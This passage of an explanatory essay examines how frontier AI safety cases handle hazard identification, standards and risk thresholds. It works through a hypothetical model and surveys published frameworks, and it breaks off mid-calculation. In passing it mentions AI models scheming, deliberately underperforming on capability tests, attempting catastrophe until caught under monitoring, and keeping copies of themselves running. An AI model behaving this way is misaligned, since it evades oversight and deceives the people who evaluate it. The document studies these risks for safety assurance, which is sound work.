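# What a frontier AI safety case must claim about hazards and standards

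## What a safety case is and what it is made of

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The practice comes from industries where a failure can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its first formal use to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

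The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer who had no part in writing it looks for weak points, and the result goes to whoever must decide, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer must persuade them otherwise. Good practice is to begin the case during the system's design and keep revising it after release, because people keep finding new uses for the system and new ways around its safeguards.

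### The four components

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a case for an imaginary model, the scope covers the model (its trillion parameters and how the developer trained them), who can use it (anyone with a free account) and the safeguard (an AI assistant that flags suspicious use to staff). The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. Scope is hard to define for frontier AI because people use these models for almost anything, and Buhl and colleagues concede that assessing every possible risk scenario one by one is virtually impossible.

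Objectives define what "safe enough" means. For example, an objective might treat the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year. Early cases might use a looser objective, or a proxy such as a limit on the model's capabilities. The top claim is that the system meets its objectives, and the rest of the case serves to establish it. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to word this claim for a frontier model as an open problem. They also say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for such a system.

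Arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. A developer might estimate the risk directly, compare the system with another one, or show that it follows accepted guidelines. Buhl and colleagues adapt these three options from European railway regulation. Most AI work has gone into direct estimates, where the most common argument is that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm (an inability argument). In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model has the capability and relies on measures around it. Other arguments rely on the model reliably behaving well, or on the judgement of other AI systems that have checked it. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to be used first and to become harder to support as models improved. They could offer no well-established methods for supporting the other kinds.

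Evidence is the observable material on which a safety case rests, such as test results, analyses, expert judgements and records of plans and procedures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence used in AI safety cases into several kinds, including behavioural tests, comparisons with benchmarks, structured expert judgement and explanations of a model's behaviour. Evidence such as a table of test scores supports a claim of safety only when someone explains why it bears on safety.

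### A small example, and how to draw it

A company wants to sell access to a hypothetical model, M, over the internet for a year. It worries that a customer might get M to write an attack on a power grid, or that M might carry one out by itself in the middle of a long task.

The top claim could read: "During a year of monitored access, the risk that M causes a major blackout stays below the company's limit." Two subclaims support it. The first is that customers cannot get usable attack code out of M, and the evidence is a report from outside testers who spent weeks trying to get past its filters. The second is that M cannot mount such an attack alone, and the evidence is the results of runs on a simulated grid. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence and subclaims to the top claim. Here, it is that M could cause a blackout only in these two ways and that both are prevented,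 so the risk is below the limit. The company also has to argue that the results from the simulated grid apply to a real one.

Engineers often draw this as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British association called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), calls a claim a "goal" and puts it in a rectangle. M's top claim goes in a rectangle at the top of the page. A parallelogram below it contains the "strategy", a few words on how the argument runs, such as "argue over each identified route". Arrows with solid heads lead from the strategy to the two subclaims, each in its own rectangle, and from each subclaim to a circle, called a "solution", that names a piece of evidence. Arrows with hollow heads lead to background information. This can be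 context (such as the list of routes), an oval marked J with a justification (a reason for arguing this way), or an oval marked A with an assumption, which SCSC defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

M's diagram needs an oval marked A, for assumption, because the argument fails if there is a third route. SCSC's teaching example has an oval of this kind containing the text "All credible hazards have been identified". In another SCSC example, an oval marked J, for justification, contains a standard that permits the chosen method. These are illustrations for beginners, and the notation also allows an author to put either statement in a rectangle as a claim and support it with evidence. Even so, the examples place both the search for hazards and the appeal to a standard at the side of the page, where no evidence has to support them.

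A GSN diagram does not prove the argument it shows, as SCSC points out, but it lets readers see which step to challenge. Feakins and colleagues challenge a step in an inability argument that researchers at the AI Security Institute published. That argument supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly with evidence, with no reasoning in between. GSN allows evidence to support a claim directly, so the objection must be that too much reasoning is missing between this evidence and this claim. A test report is enough to support a claim as modest as "M failed all the simulated runs", but "no risk" needs a good deal of argument.

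### Hazard, hazardous event, risk

Feakins and colleagues distinguish three terms that everyday English often mixes up, using definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. Somebody slipping on it would be the hazardous event, and the risk depends on how many people use the stairs and how far they would fall.

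AI writers tend to use "threat model" for a particular way things go wrong, which is close to a hazardous event, but the terms don't match exactly. Feakins and colleagues list "CBRN capabilities" (the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) as a hazardous event. By the definition they quote, though, a capability looks more like a hazard, and the event would be a user getting working instructions.

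Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce the risk. The risk that remains after all measures is the residual risk, which a named party must accept. That party is normally the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety. Feakins and colleagues give an AI example in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that a training method cut scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The risk from the remaining scheming would be residual risk for the developer to accept. These percentages measure only frequency, whereas risk as defined above also includes severity.

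### As low as reasonably practicable

British law lets a duty holder accept residual risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal set the test in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. The duty holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its own staff, gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

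Between those extremes the arithmetic can help. Suppose that the company behind M puts the chance of a major blackout at 1 in 10,000 over the year and values the harm at £500 million. A second monitoring system would halve the chance. The benefit is then

½ × 1/10,000 × £500,000,000 = £25,000.

If the system costs £100,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the cost is four times the benefit. Under ALARP, the company has to buy it unless that ratio is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for deciding this, but it does record some rules of thumb that go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. At a factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £250,000, so it would have to buy the system. It could turn down a system that cost £1 million, which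 is forty times the benefit.

The invented calculation follows one in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. In HSE's example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure many. Removing that risk is worth £9,283 over 25 years, and HSE concludes that spending around £93,000 might be reasonable.

This result depends on the estimate of M's chance of causing a blackout. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is £250,000, the £1 million system again costs four times the benefit, and the company was wrong to refuse it. HSE therefore asks for a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with less favourable inputs, and accepts that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. For a new kind of AI model, an estimate accurate to within a factor of three would be remarkably good. Catastrophic risk makes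 the method even harder to apply. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity seems to be infinite, and they look to ALARP to ease the difficulty. It is hard to see how it would, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the comparison sets no limit on spending.

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE's inspectors first ask whether the duty holder follows relevant good practice, meaning the measures that the regulator accepts as the normal minimum for a known hazard. A duty holder who departs from good practice must show that the alternative works at least as well, and cannot justify the departure by cost-benefit analysis alone. Where a technology is new and has little established good practice, HSE expects the duty holder to follow what exists and then reason from first principles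 about whether more is possible. Frontier AI is close to that position. Feakins and colleagues find no settled body of regulations and standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements.

### Setting goals and setting rules

ALARP is an example of goal-based regulation, which sets the required outcome and leaves the operator to show how it will be achieved. Prescriptive regulation specifies the design or the procedure. For M, a prescriptive rule might name the filter to install and the tests to run before release, whereas a goal-based rule would require the company to reduce the risk of a blackout as far as is reasonably practicable and to demonstrate that it has done so. A safety case is the natural way to present that demonstration.

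Buhl and colleagues compare the strengths and weaknesses of specific rules and safety cases. Outsiders can read and check a specific rule, and a developer knows when it has complied. But the regulator has to know which measures work, and in AI it often doesn't. An outdated rule can also keep poor practice in place. Safety cases put the burden on the developer, who has more information, but the regulator then has to carry out a long, technical review that depends on judgement, and it may accept a bad case. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI and specific rules where the risk is better understood. They also suggest that regulators could turn the best practices from safety cases into precise rules for later systems of similar capability.

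Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. They argue that a safety case changes over time and is specific to its context, while a hard standard is rigid. HSE's practice suggests that the conflict is milder than it sounds. The law it enforces sets a goal, and its inspectors use good practice as the baseline, but a duty holder can still argue for another way of meeting it.

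### Three documents that are easy to confuse

AI companies already publish a lot about safety, but little of it is a safety case. Much better known is the safety framework, a developer's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. In a framework, the company typically names some dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds and promises extra safeguards for any model that crosses one. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework by November 2025.

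Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must justify the framework itself, as well as check the model against it. The developer must explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release. If the thresholds are in the wrong place, even perfect compliance with them shows very little.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model, reporting test results and describing the safeguards. It comes closer to a safety case because it covers a single system, and Buhl and colleagues think that system cards "arguably already make inability arguments". But a system card generally doesn't state a top claim or explain why its tests and safeguards suffice, so the reader has to supply that argument.

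### Where process and standards might fit

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must ultimately make a claim about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough." Its conclusion cannot be a claim about the product, such as that the design adheres to safety standards, or about process, such as that the developer tested with the best available techniques. Both kinds of claim still appear in their scheme as support for the conclusion. The first item of evidence in their sketch is a report on how the developer identified risks, including its method and outside verification, and guidelines are one of their three bases for an argument. Feakins and colleagues give process even more weight. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of certain decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that not crashing in testing is only one part of the case.

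In the case of M, suppose a thief could copy the model and run it with the filters off. That would be a third route to a blackout, and testing the first two would not reveal it. Whether anyone finds it in time depends on how the company searches for hazards, and perhaps on whether it follows a standard that covers theft. Should a developer therefore have to claim, with evidence, that it searched for hazards systematically and met recognised standards? If so, are those claims necessary for the top claim, or are they supporting evidence that a reviewer may weigh and find insufficient?

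## The claims that published AI frameworks ask for

Most proposals for frontier AI safety cases build on a few papers from 2024. Aviation and nuclear power already offered a general method, but nobody had worked out what a developer would have to claim about a model that people can use for almost anything. All these papers depend on the developer having found the important hazards, but they treat that work very differently. It is sometimes a premise of the argument, sometimes a report included as evidence, and sometimes an unsupported assumption. Standards play a much smaller part in these papers.

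### From a deployment decision to a risk estimate

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for building a case. They modelled these on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences.

1. Define the system and the decision. The system includes the models, the other software and the people who run it. The decision is something specific, such as giving 1,000 beta testers access through a chat window.
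2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. "The system won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to check, so the developer replaces it with narrower statements, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will stay on the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about deployment. One might be that outsiders cannot steal the weights without help from an AI system. Auditors could check this by trying to break in.
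4. Decompose the system into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one copy of GPT-4 and a second model that watches its outputs.
5. Assess each subsystem. The developer looks for ways in which it could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and argues that they are unlikely enough.
6. Assess interactions between subsystems. Thousands of copies might all misbehave at once, before anyone could respond, or pool what they know to do something that no single copy could.

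The developer has to search for hazards at three points: when listing the unacceptable outcomes (step 2), when looking for ways one subsystem could cause them (step 5), and when looking for ways several subsystems could cause them together (step 6). If an outcome is missing from the list, nobody looks for ways it could happen in the later steps.

Developers may also attach a probability to each claim and combine these into one estimate. The obvious way to do this for step 5 is to suppose that each of n subsystems has the same independent chance p of causing an unacceptable outcome. The overall risk is then

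1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a million copies and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that comes to 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because a developer who notices one failed attempt can act before the next. Suppose that the company withdraws every copy as soon as it catches one trying to cause a catastrophe. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance c of being noticed and stopped, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing, the chance that success comes first is

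s / (s + c).

With s at 1% and c at 49%, this is 2%, which the developer multiplies by the chance that any serious attempt happens at all. The formula treats attempts as independent, but a model that fails unnoticed might learn from the failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some practice attempts before measuring s and c. The developer can still measure s and c only for the kinds of attempt that someone has thought to simulate.

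Clymer and colleagues also introduced the four categories of argument that much of the later work uses: inability, control, trustworthiness (the system reliably behaves well) and deference (other AI systems judge it to be safe). Their inability argument requires that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the categories in this order as their systems became more powerful.

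Whether a developer argues from inability or trustworthiness, it needs to have considered enough cases. An inability argument can fail because nobody thought of a particular attack, and a trustworthiness argument can fail because nobody tested the model in a particular situation. For trustworthiness arguments, Clymer and colleagues worry about inputs so rare that testers never come across them, although some user eventually will.

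### Six premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues give the standard inability argument six premises:

1. A red team (testers who play the part of attackers) has identified strategies that users or the AI system could follow to cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real thing, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
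3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning extra training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain incapable throughout the period of deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI system at finding strategies for causing unacceptable outcomes.

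In one example, the unacceptable outcome might be that terrorists build a biological weapon with the system's help. The strategy is to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of questions about developing such weapons.

The premise about competitiveness is the closest Clymer and colleagues come to a completeness claim, the claim that no hazard large enough to matter is missing. They accept that red teams will miss some routes to disaster, so the developer argues that attackers are unlikely to do much better than its own testers. The developer therefore has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed. The system itself might also think of a new route, so Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well it plans.

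This claim is easier to defend than completeness, but still not easy. Suppose 20 testers spend six weeks, or 120 person-weeks in total, looking for ways to misuse the hypothetical model M. If M has a million customers and one in 10,000 means harm, 100 attackers have a year to try. Even if they spend only a tenth of their time on it, they put in 520 person-weeks, more than four times the testers' effort. The testers can fine-tune M and probably know it better, but a developer would have to explain why these advantages make up for the difference in hours.

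The comparison also assumes an opponent looking for a route to harm, such as a terrorist or a scheming model. It makes much less sense for accidents, where a model causes a disaster that nobody intended. For accidents, the developer needs some other reason to think that the list of hazards is good enough.

Clymer and colleagues add a second line of defence, which they call a margin of safety. Testers are unlikely to discover the best scaffolding for a model, meaning the software around it that lets it use tools or work through a long task. A developer can allow for this by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, plainly has a large margin. A large margin protects against better attempts to cause a listed hazard but gives little protection against an unlisted one, because nobody has measured how far the model is from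 causing it.

Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence, but only for weaker systems. They think a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

Standards do not appear in any of the six premises. Clymer and colleagues instead recommend that regulators turn guidance on safety cases into hard standards as far as possible and review each case alongside an opposing "risk case".

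### How much risk the top claim allows

In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the top claim is that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during the deployment window, the period that the approval covers, is below an acceptable threshold. Their example threshold is 0.1%, and their examples of a catastrophe are billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They want much lower thresholds for worse outcomes, above all for humanity losing control of its future.

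The sample case by Buhl and colleagues sets a far stricter limit of 10⁻⁷ a year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% is 10,000 times as high if their window lasts a year. If the window lasts a month and is renewed each time at the same level of risk, 0.1% adds up to about 1.2% a year, roughly 120,000 times as high as the limit in the sample case.

The difference becomes easier to picture across an industry. Suppose that 20 models are in use at any time for ten years, that each just meets its threshold every year, and that their risks are independent. At 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is

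1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

At 10⁻⁷ for each model, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 1 in 50,000. Both per-model figures are illustrations rather than considered proposals for what society should accept, and the two papers define the harm differently. But a regulator that adopted 0.1% for each model would accept close to a one-in-five chance of disaster within ten years.

A strict risk limit is useful only if the evidence can show that a system meets it. Besides the risk identification report, Buhl and colleagues list four items of evidence in their sample case: a consultation with experts to set red lines for the model's capabilities, a report on capability tests, a report by external red-teamers, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. None of these is an estimate of the probability that 1,000 people die. A developer could use them to show that the model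 stays below its red lines, but would still have to explain how that keeps the risk under one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch might not be sound or sufficient, even for 2024 systems.

The number also makes the search for hazards harder to overlook. If the listed hazards account for a risk of 6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, all the hazards missing from the list must add up to less than 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about one chance in 25 million. To support that claim, the risk identification report would need far more than evidence that the developer followed a sensible method.

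In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set no numerical threshold for risk. Their top claim is that the system poses no "unacceptable" risk, and they leave others to decide what is acceptable, given the benefits. They argue that nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI, and that connecting test scores to one would make the result look more rigorous than it was. They concede that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A month earlier, two of them, Marie Buhl and Jonas Schuett, had co-written the sample case with the figure of 10⁻⁷.

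Both positions are defensible, but a numerical threshold lets a reviewer show that a case falls short, whereas two people can read the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk is "unacceptable". Buhl and colleagues expected objectives to become more quantitative as methods improved. They also mention comparative objectives, such as the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver, but there is no equally obvious baseline for a frontier model.

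### What has to hold at each step of a cyber argument

Goemans and colleagues worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a simpler notation than GSN. When they break a claim into parts, they add a side-claim that the parts cover all of it, and when they replace something untestable with a test, they add a side-claim that the test is a fair substitute. Readers can then see where the argument depends on nothing having been left out.

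Cyber risk is one branch of a larger case, alongside branches for weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The side-claim at this level is that the developer has identified all major areas of risk, and that risks which are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support it mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments. Developers could also cite a recognised hazard analysis, such as FMEA or System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This is very close to a claim that the developer identified hazards systematically. But Goemans and colleagues don't develop this level of the case, because it is outside the scope of their template.

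The cyber branch divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. The side-claim that these categories cover every attack is true by definition, so it is assumed without evidence. The logic is sound, but the division doesn't help the developer find attacks that nobody has thought of, because they all count as novel.

The claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk rests directly on three pieces of evidence: a plan to monitor the model and the wider threat landscape after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues raise their own objections to this claim, which they call defeaters. The harm might come faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. If the company has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model. The claim relies on a promise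 to find hazards after release instead of finding them before, which is reasonable only for hazards that give some warning.

Conventional attacks allow a more thorough search. Goemans and colleagues build each "risk model" from an attacker, a method and a target, for example a person without technical skills who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Four kinds of attacker, six methods and three kinds of target would give 72 combinations. They recommend testing at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This holds only if attacks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. If only the easiest combinations were tested, a model that was poor at simple attacks but unusually good at one advanced technique would pass.

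The developer must also justify its choice of risk models, by citing work from an authoritative third party or by having outsiders validate its own. Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some attack methods secret, so even a careful developer may not know about them.

The rest of the argument concerns testing on proxy tasks, which are "capture the flag" exercises where the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. This part adds two more side-claims, that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the tasks and every main reason why a test might understate the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues assume both without giving evidence.

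Standards appear only near the bottom, as evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. A developer could show that it followed guidelines from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or present the results of an audit against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Goemans and colleagues treat such evidence as less direct than the test records. A reviewer could learn something from the audit about how carefully the company works, but very little about whether it chose the right attacks to test.

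At the end of the paper, Goemans and colleagues ask how a developer could know it has identified all relevant risk models. They call dealing with this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

### What later work changed

Four of the template's authors also worked on *Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues for the AI Security Institute. The paper, which shares its main title with Clymer and colleagues' work, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers. It also connects safety cases to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

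In the institute's post about the paper, Buhl and colleagues give examples of open problems, including how to word the top claim, which notation works best for frontier AI, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far arguments and test results generalise. Others are how much a developer can rely on capability tests and whether future models might deliberately do badly in them. The examples don't include the completeness of a hazard list or conformance to standards, though the paper has a more detailed list. The post also describes using a safety case to check a new system against the developer's safety framework. The hazards then come from the framework, so any that it omits will also be missing from the safety case unless the developer looks further.

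In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues object to assessing a model's capabilities apart from the setting in which people use it. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon causes harm only if somebody wants the weapon and has the materials. They therefore make the argument about the model part of an argument about the whole system, which is in turn part of an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".

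Their example of a satellite that detects wildfires shows how hazards shape the rest of a case. The engineers identified two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire, or might go to one that doesn't exist. To address missed fires, they required the system to locate each fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours and detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area. They also set a limit on false alarms, based on the existing service's average of 52 a month. Because each requirement came from a hazard, a third hazard that the engineers overlooked would have had no requirement, and a system that passed every test could still be dangerous.

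Habli and colleagues therefore call confidence that all hazardous scenarios have been identified "fundamental". In their diagram, a black square marks where the case depends on this confidence and refers to a separate confidence argument, in which the developer explains how people generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios. This is better than simply marking it as an assumption, with an oval labelled A, because a reviewer can examine the developer's argument.

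However, the confidence argument belongs to the part of the case about the system. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt Clymer and colleagues' four categories and argue over one capability at a time, but they include no matching argument that the list of capabilities is complete. A wildfire detector has one job, so its engineers can plausibly list the ways it might go wrong. The developer of a frontier model would need the confidence argument more and would find it much harder to write.

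A "grounded" case connects technical measures, such as a model's accuracy, to established safety practice, including requirements derived from hazards. Being grounded does not require the developer to claim to meet a particular standard. Habli and colleagues favour goals over prescriptive standards in fast-changing industries, where the standards may fall behind.

By 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* could draw on 112 earlier studies. Its team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used them to design reusable templates. The team sorts claims into assertions, constraints and statements about capability. The paper covers more than catastrophic risks, and its case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

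The CSIRO team also questions how far a safety case can rely on completeness. Traditional cases depend partly on evidence that engineers have analysed all the hazards. With AI, people discover capabilities after training, and a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that use it. The team therefore sees a shift under way from completeness to adaptability, in which a case is credible because it is open to revision, not because it was exhaustive once. This approach suits hazards that cause small failures first, but it is much less reassuring about a single catastrophic event, since revising the safety case afterwards would be of little use.

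When there is no correct answer to test against, the team describes arguing by comparison, for example that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. The developer can then set aside the hazards both systems share and concentrate on the new ones, but those are the hazards people are most likely to miss.

In the process that the CSIRO team outlines, the developer identifies hazards before building the safety case, then uses the results of its risk assessments to decide which claims the case needs. Afterwards, a government body or accredited reviewer could check the case against ISO 42001 or a national AI safety standard.

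In the table below, a "claim" is a statement the developer must argue for, and an "assumption" is one the case takes as given.

| Framework | Top claim | Harms in scope | Hazard identification | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | The probability of catastrophe during the deployment window is below a threshold, such as 0.1% | Catastrophes from misuse or from AI acting alone | Claim: the red team found strategies for causing harm and is "sufficiently competitive" | Not among the premises; regulators could derive standards from safety cases |
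| Buhl and colleagues, sample case | The chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10⁻⁷ a year | Catastrophes that dangerous capabilities make possible | Evidence: a risk identification report | Not in the list of evidence; guidelines can be the basis of an argument |
| Goemans and colleagues | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Cyberattacks | Claim for the choice of risk areas and risk models; assumption for the split into conventional and novel attacks | Evidence: testing guidelines and ISO 42001 audits |
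| Buhl and colleagues, post for the AI Security Institute | Left open | Risks in the developer's safety framework | Not discussed as part of the case | Not discussed |
| Habli and colleagues, whole system | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | Harms from the system in its setting | Claim, with its own confidence argument | No claim of conformance; established safety practice guides the case |
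| Habli and colleagues, general-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Outcomes that the developer defines as unacceptable | No separate claim that the list of capabilities is complete | No claim of conformance |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | Deploying or operating the system poses no unacceptable risk | Varies with the system; not limited to catastrophes | Input: risk assessments determine the claims | A reviewer can check the case against them |

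## Must the case claim that all serious hazards were found?

Published frameworks disagree about how the search for hazards should enter a safety case. Whether a developer can leave it out is partly a matter of logic. Take this argument about the hypothetical model M:

1. The company has controlled hazard 1, hazard 2 and so on, up to hazard n.
2. Therefore M is safe enough.

The conclusion does not follow, because the company could control every hazard on its list and M could still cause a blackout in a way that nobody had listed. The argument is valid only with another premise, the completeness claim that M has no other hazards large enough to matter.

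In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine a smaller argument with the same kind of gap. An imaginary developer claims that it needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. Three subclaims support this, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and emergency shutdown. Even if all three are true, the company could still lose a week between stages. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that each stage follows the last without delay. The conclusion then follows logically, and a reviewer can see exactly which claims to question.

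If a developer has no support for such a side-claim, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety argument, suggests using a placeholder that amounts to "something missing here". This lets the work continue while keeping the gap in the argument visible.

Practice varies on how much support a claim of completeness needs. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a review of similar arguments about security, gives "all relevant threats have been identified" as an example of an assumption. *DesCert* (2022), which is about designing software for certification, starts from a list of hazards and an argument that the list is exhaustive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a claim that the requirements on a machine-learning component are complete. To support it, engineers study how the component could contribute to a hazardous event. If they also use a checklist,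 experts have to judge whether it is sufficient.

The only honest way to avoid the completeness claim is to claim less. Buhl and colleagues allow early safety cases to cover only a few areas of risk. The claim "The risk from hazards 1 to n is below the limit" requires no premise about other hazards. But the board deciding whether to release M needs to know about all of M's risk. If it reads the narrower claim as "M is safe", it is assuming without evidence that all serious hazards were found.

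### How much room is left for missed hazards

Let R be the probability that M causes a disaster in a given year. It has two parts:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + u

Here r₁ to rₙ are the risks from the listed hazards after all controls, and u is the risk from everything that is not on the list. (Adding them counts a year twice if two hazards both cause a disaster in it, which hardly matters when the probabilities are this small.)

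Suppose the limit is 10⁻³ a year and the company has listed four hazards, each with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Together they come to 8 × 10⁻⁴, so u can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. One missed hazard of the same size would use up all of that, and two would put M over the limit.

Many small missed hazards can do the same. A hundred at 3 × 10⁻⁶ each add up to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is too much, although each is less than a sixtieth of the size of a listed one. So the company has to make a claim about the total, not just claim that no single big hazard is missing.

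The company can raise the limit on u by reducing the risk from the hazards it knows. If it halves the risk from all four, the limit rises to 6 × 10⁻⁴. If it eliminates all four, the limit rises to 10⁻³. If the true value of u is higher than that, work on the listed hazards alone cannot make M safe enough.

To be 95% confident from experience alone that u is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the company would need about 15,000 years of operation without a disaster from an unlisted hazard, but M will be on sale for only one year. Any support for the completeness claim therefore has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious place to look is the search for hazards itself.

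### Estimating what two teams missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many errors remain in a program. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes a version with two independent groups of testers, which is easy to adapt to hazards.

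Suppose that two teams search for hazards in M without talking to each other. Team A finds 20 and team B finds 18, with 12 in common. Team A has found 12 of team B's 18 hazards, or two-thirds of them. If team A is just as good at finding all the other hazards, its 20 are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 30. As a formula:

N = (20 × 18) / 12 = 30

Between them the teams have found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 hazards, which leaves an estimated four that both teams missed.

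This estimates the number of missed hazards, but the company needs to know their risk. Suppose the 26 known hazards account for the same 8 × 10⁻⁴ a year as before, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ each on average. Four more of average size would add 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the limit. If one of the four were ten times the average, it would add 3 × 10⁻⁴ by itself, and M would be over the limit. The company can't tell from this method which of these is true.

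The estimate also depends on strong assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture models by whether all errors are equally easy to find and whether all testers are equally skilled. The two-team formula still works if one team is better than the other. But it requires that each team be equally likely to find any of the hazards, and that a hazard found by one team be no more likely than any other to be found by the second.

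For AI, both assumptions tend to fail. Some hazards are famous. Any competent team will think of bioweapons, and far fewer will think of some odd interaction between two software tools. Suppose that M really has 95 hazards, of which 15 are obvious and 80 are obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 12 obvious and 8 obscure hazards, 20 in all, and they have about 10.4 in common. The formula then gives

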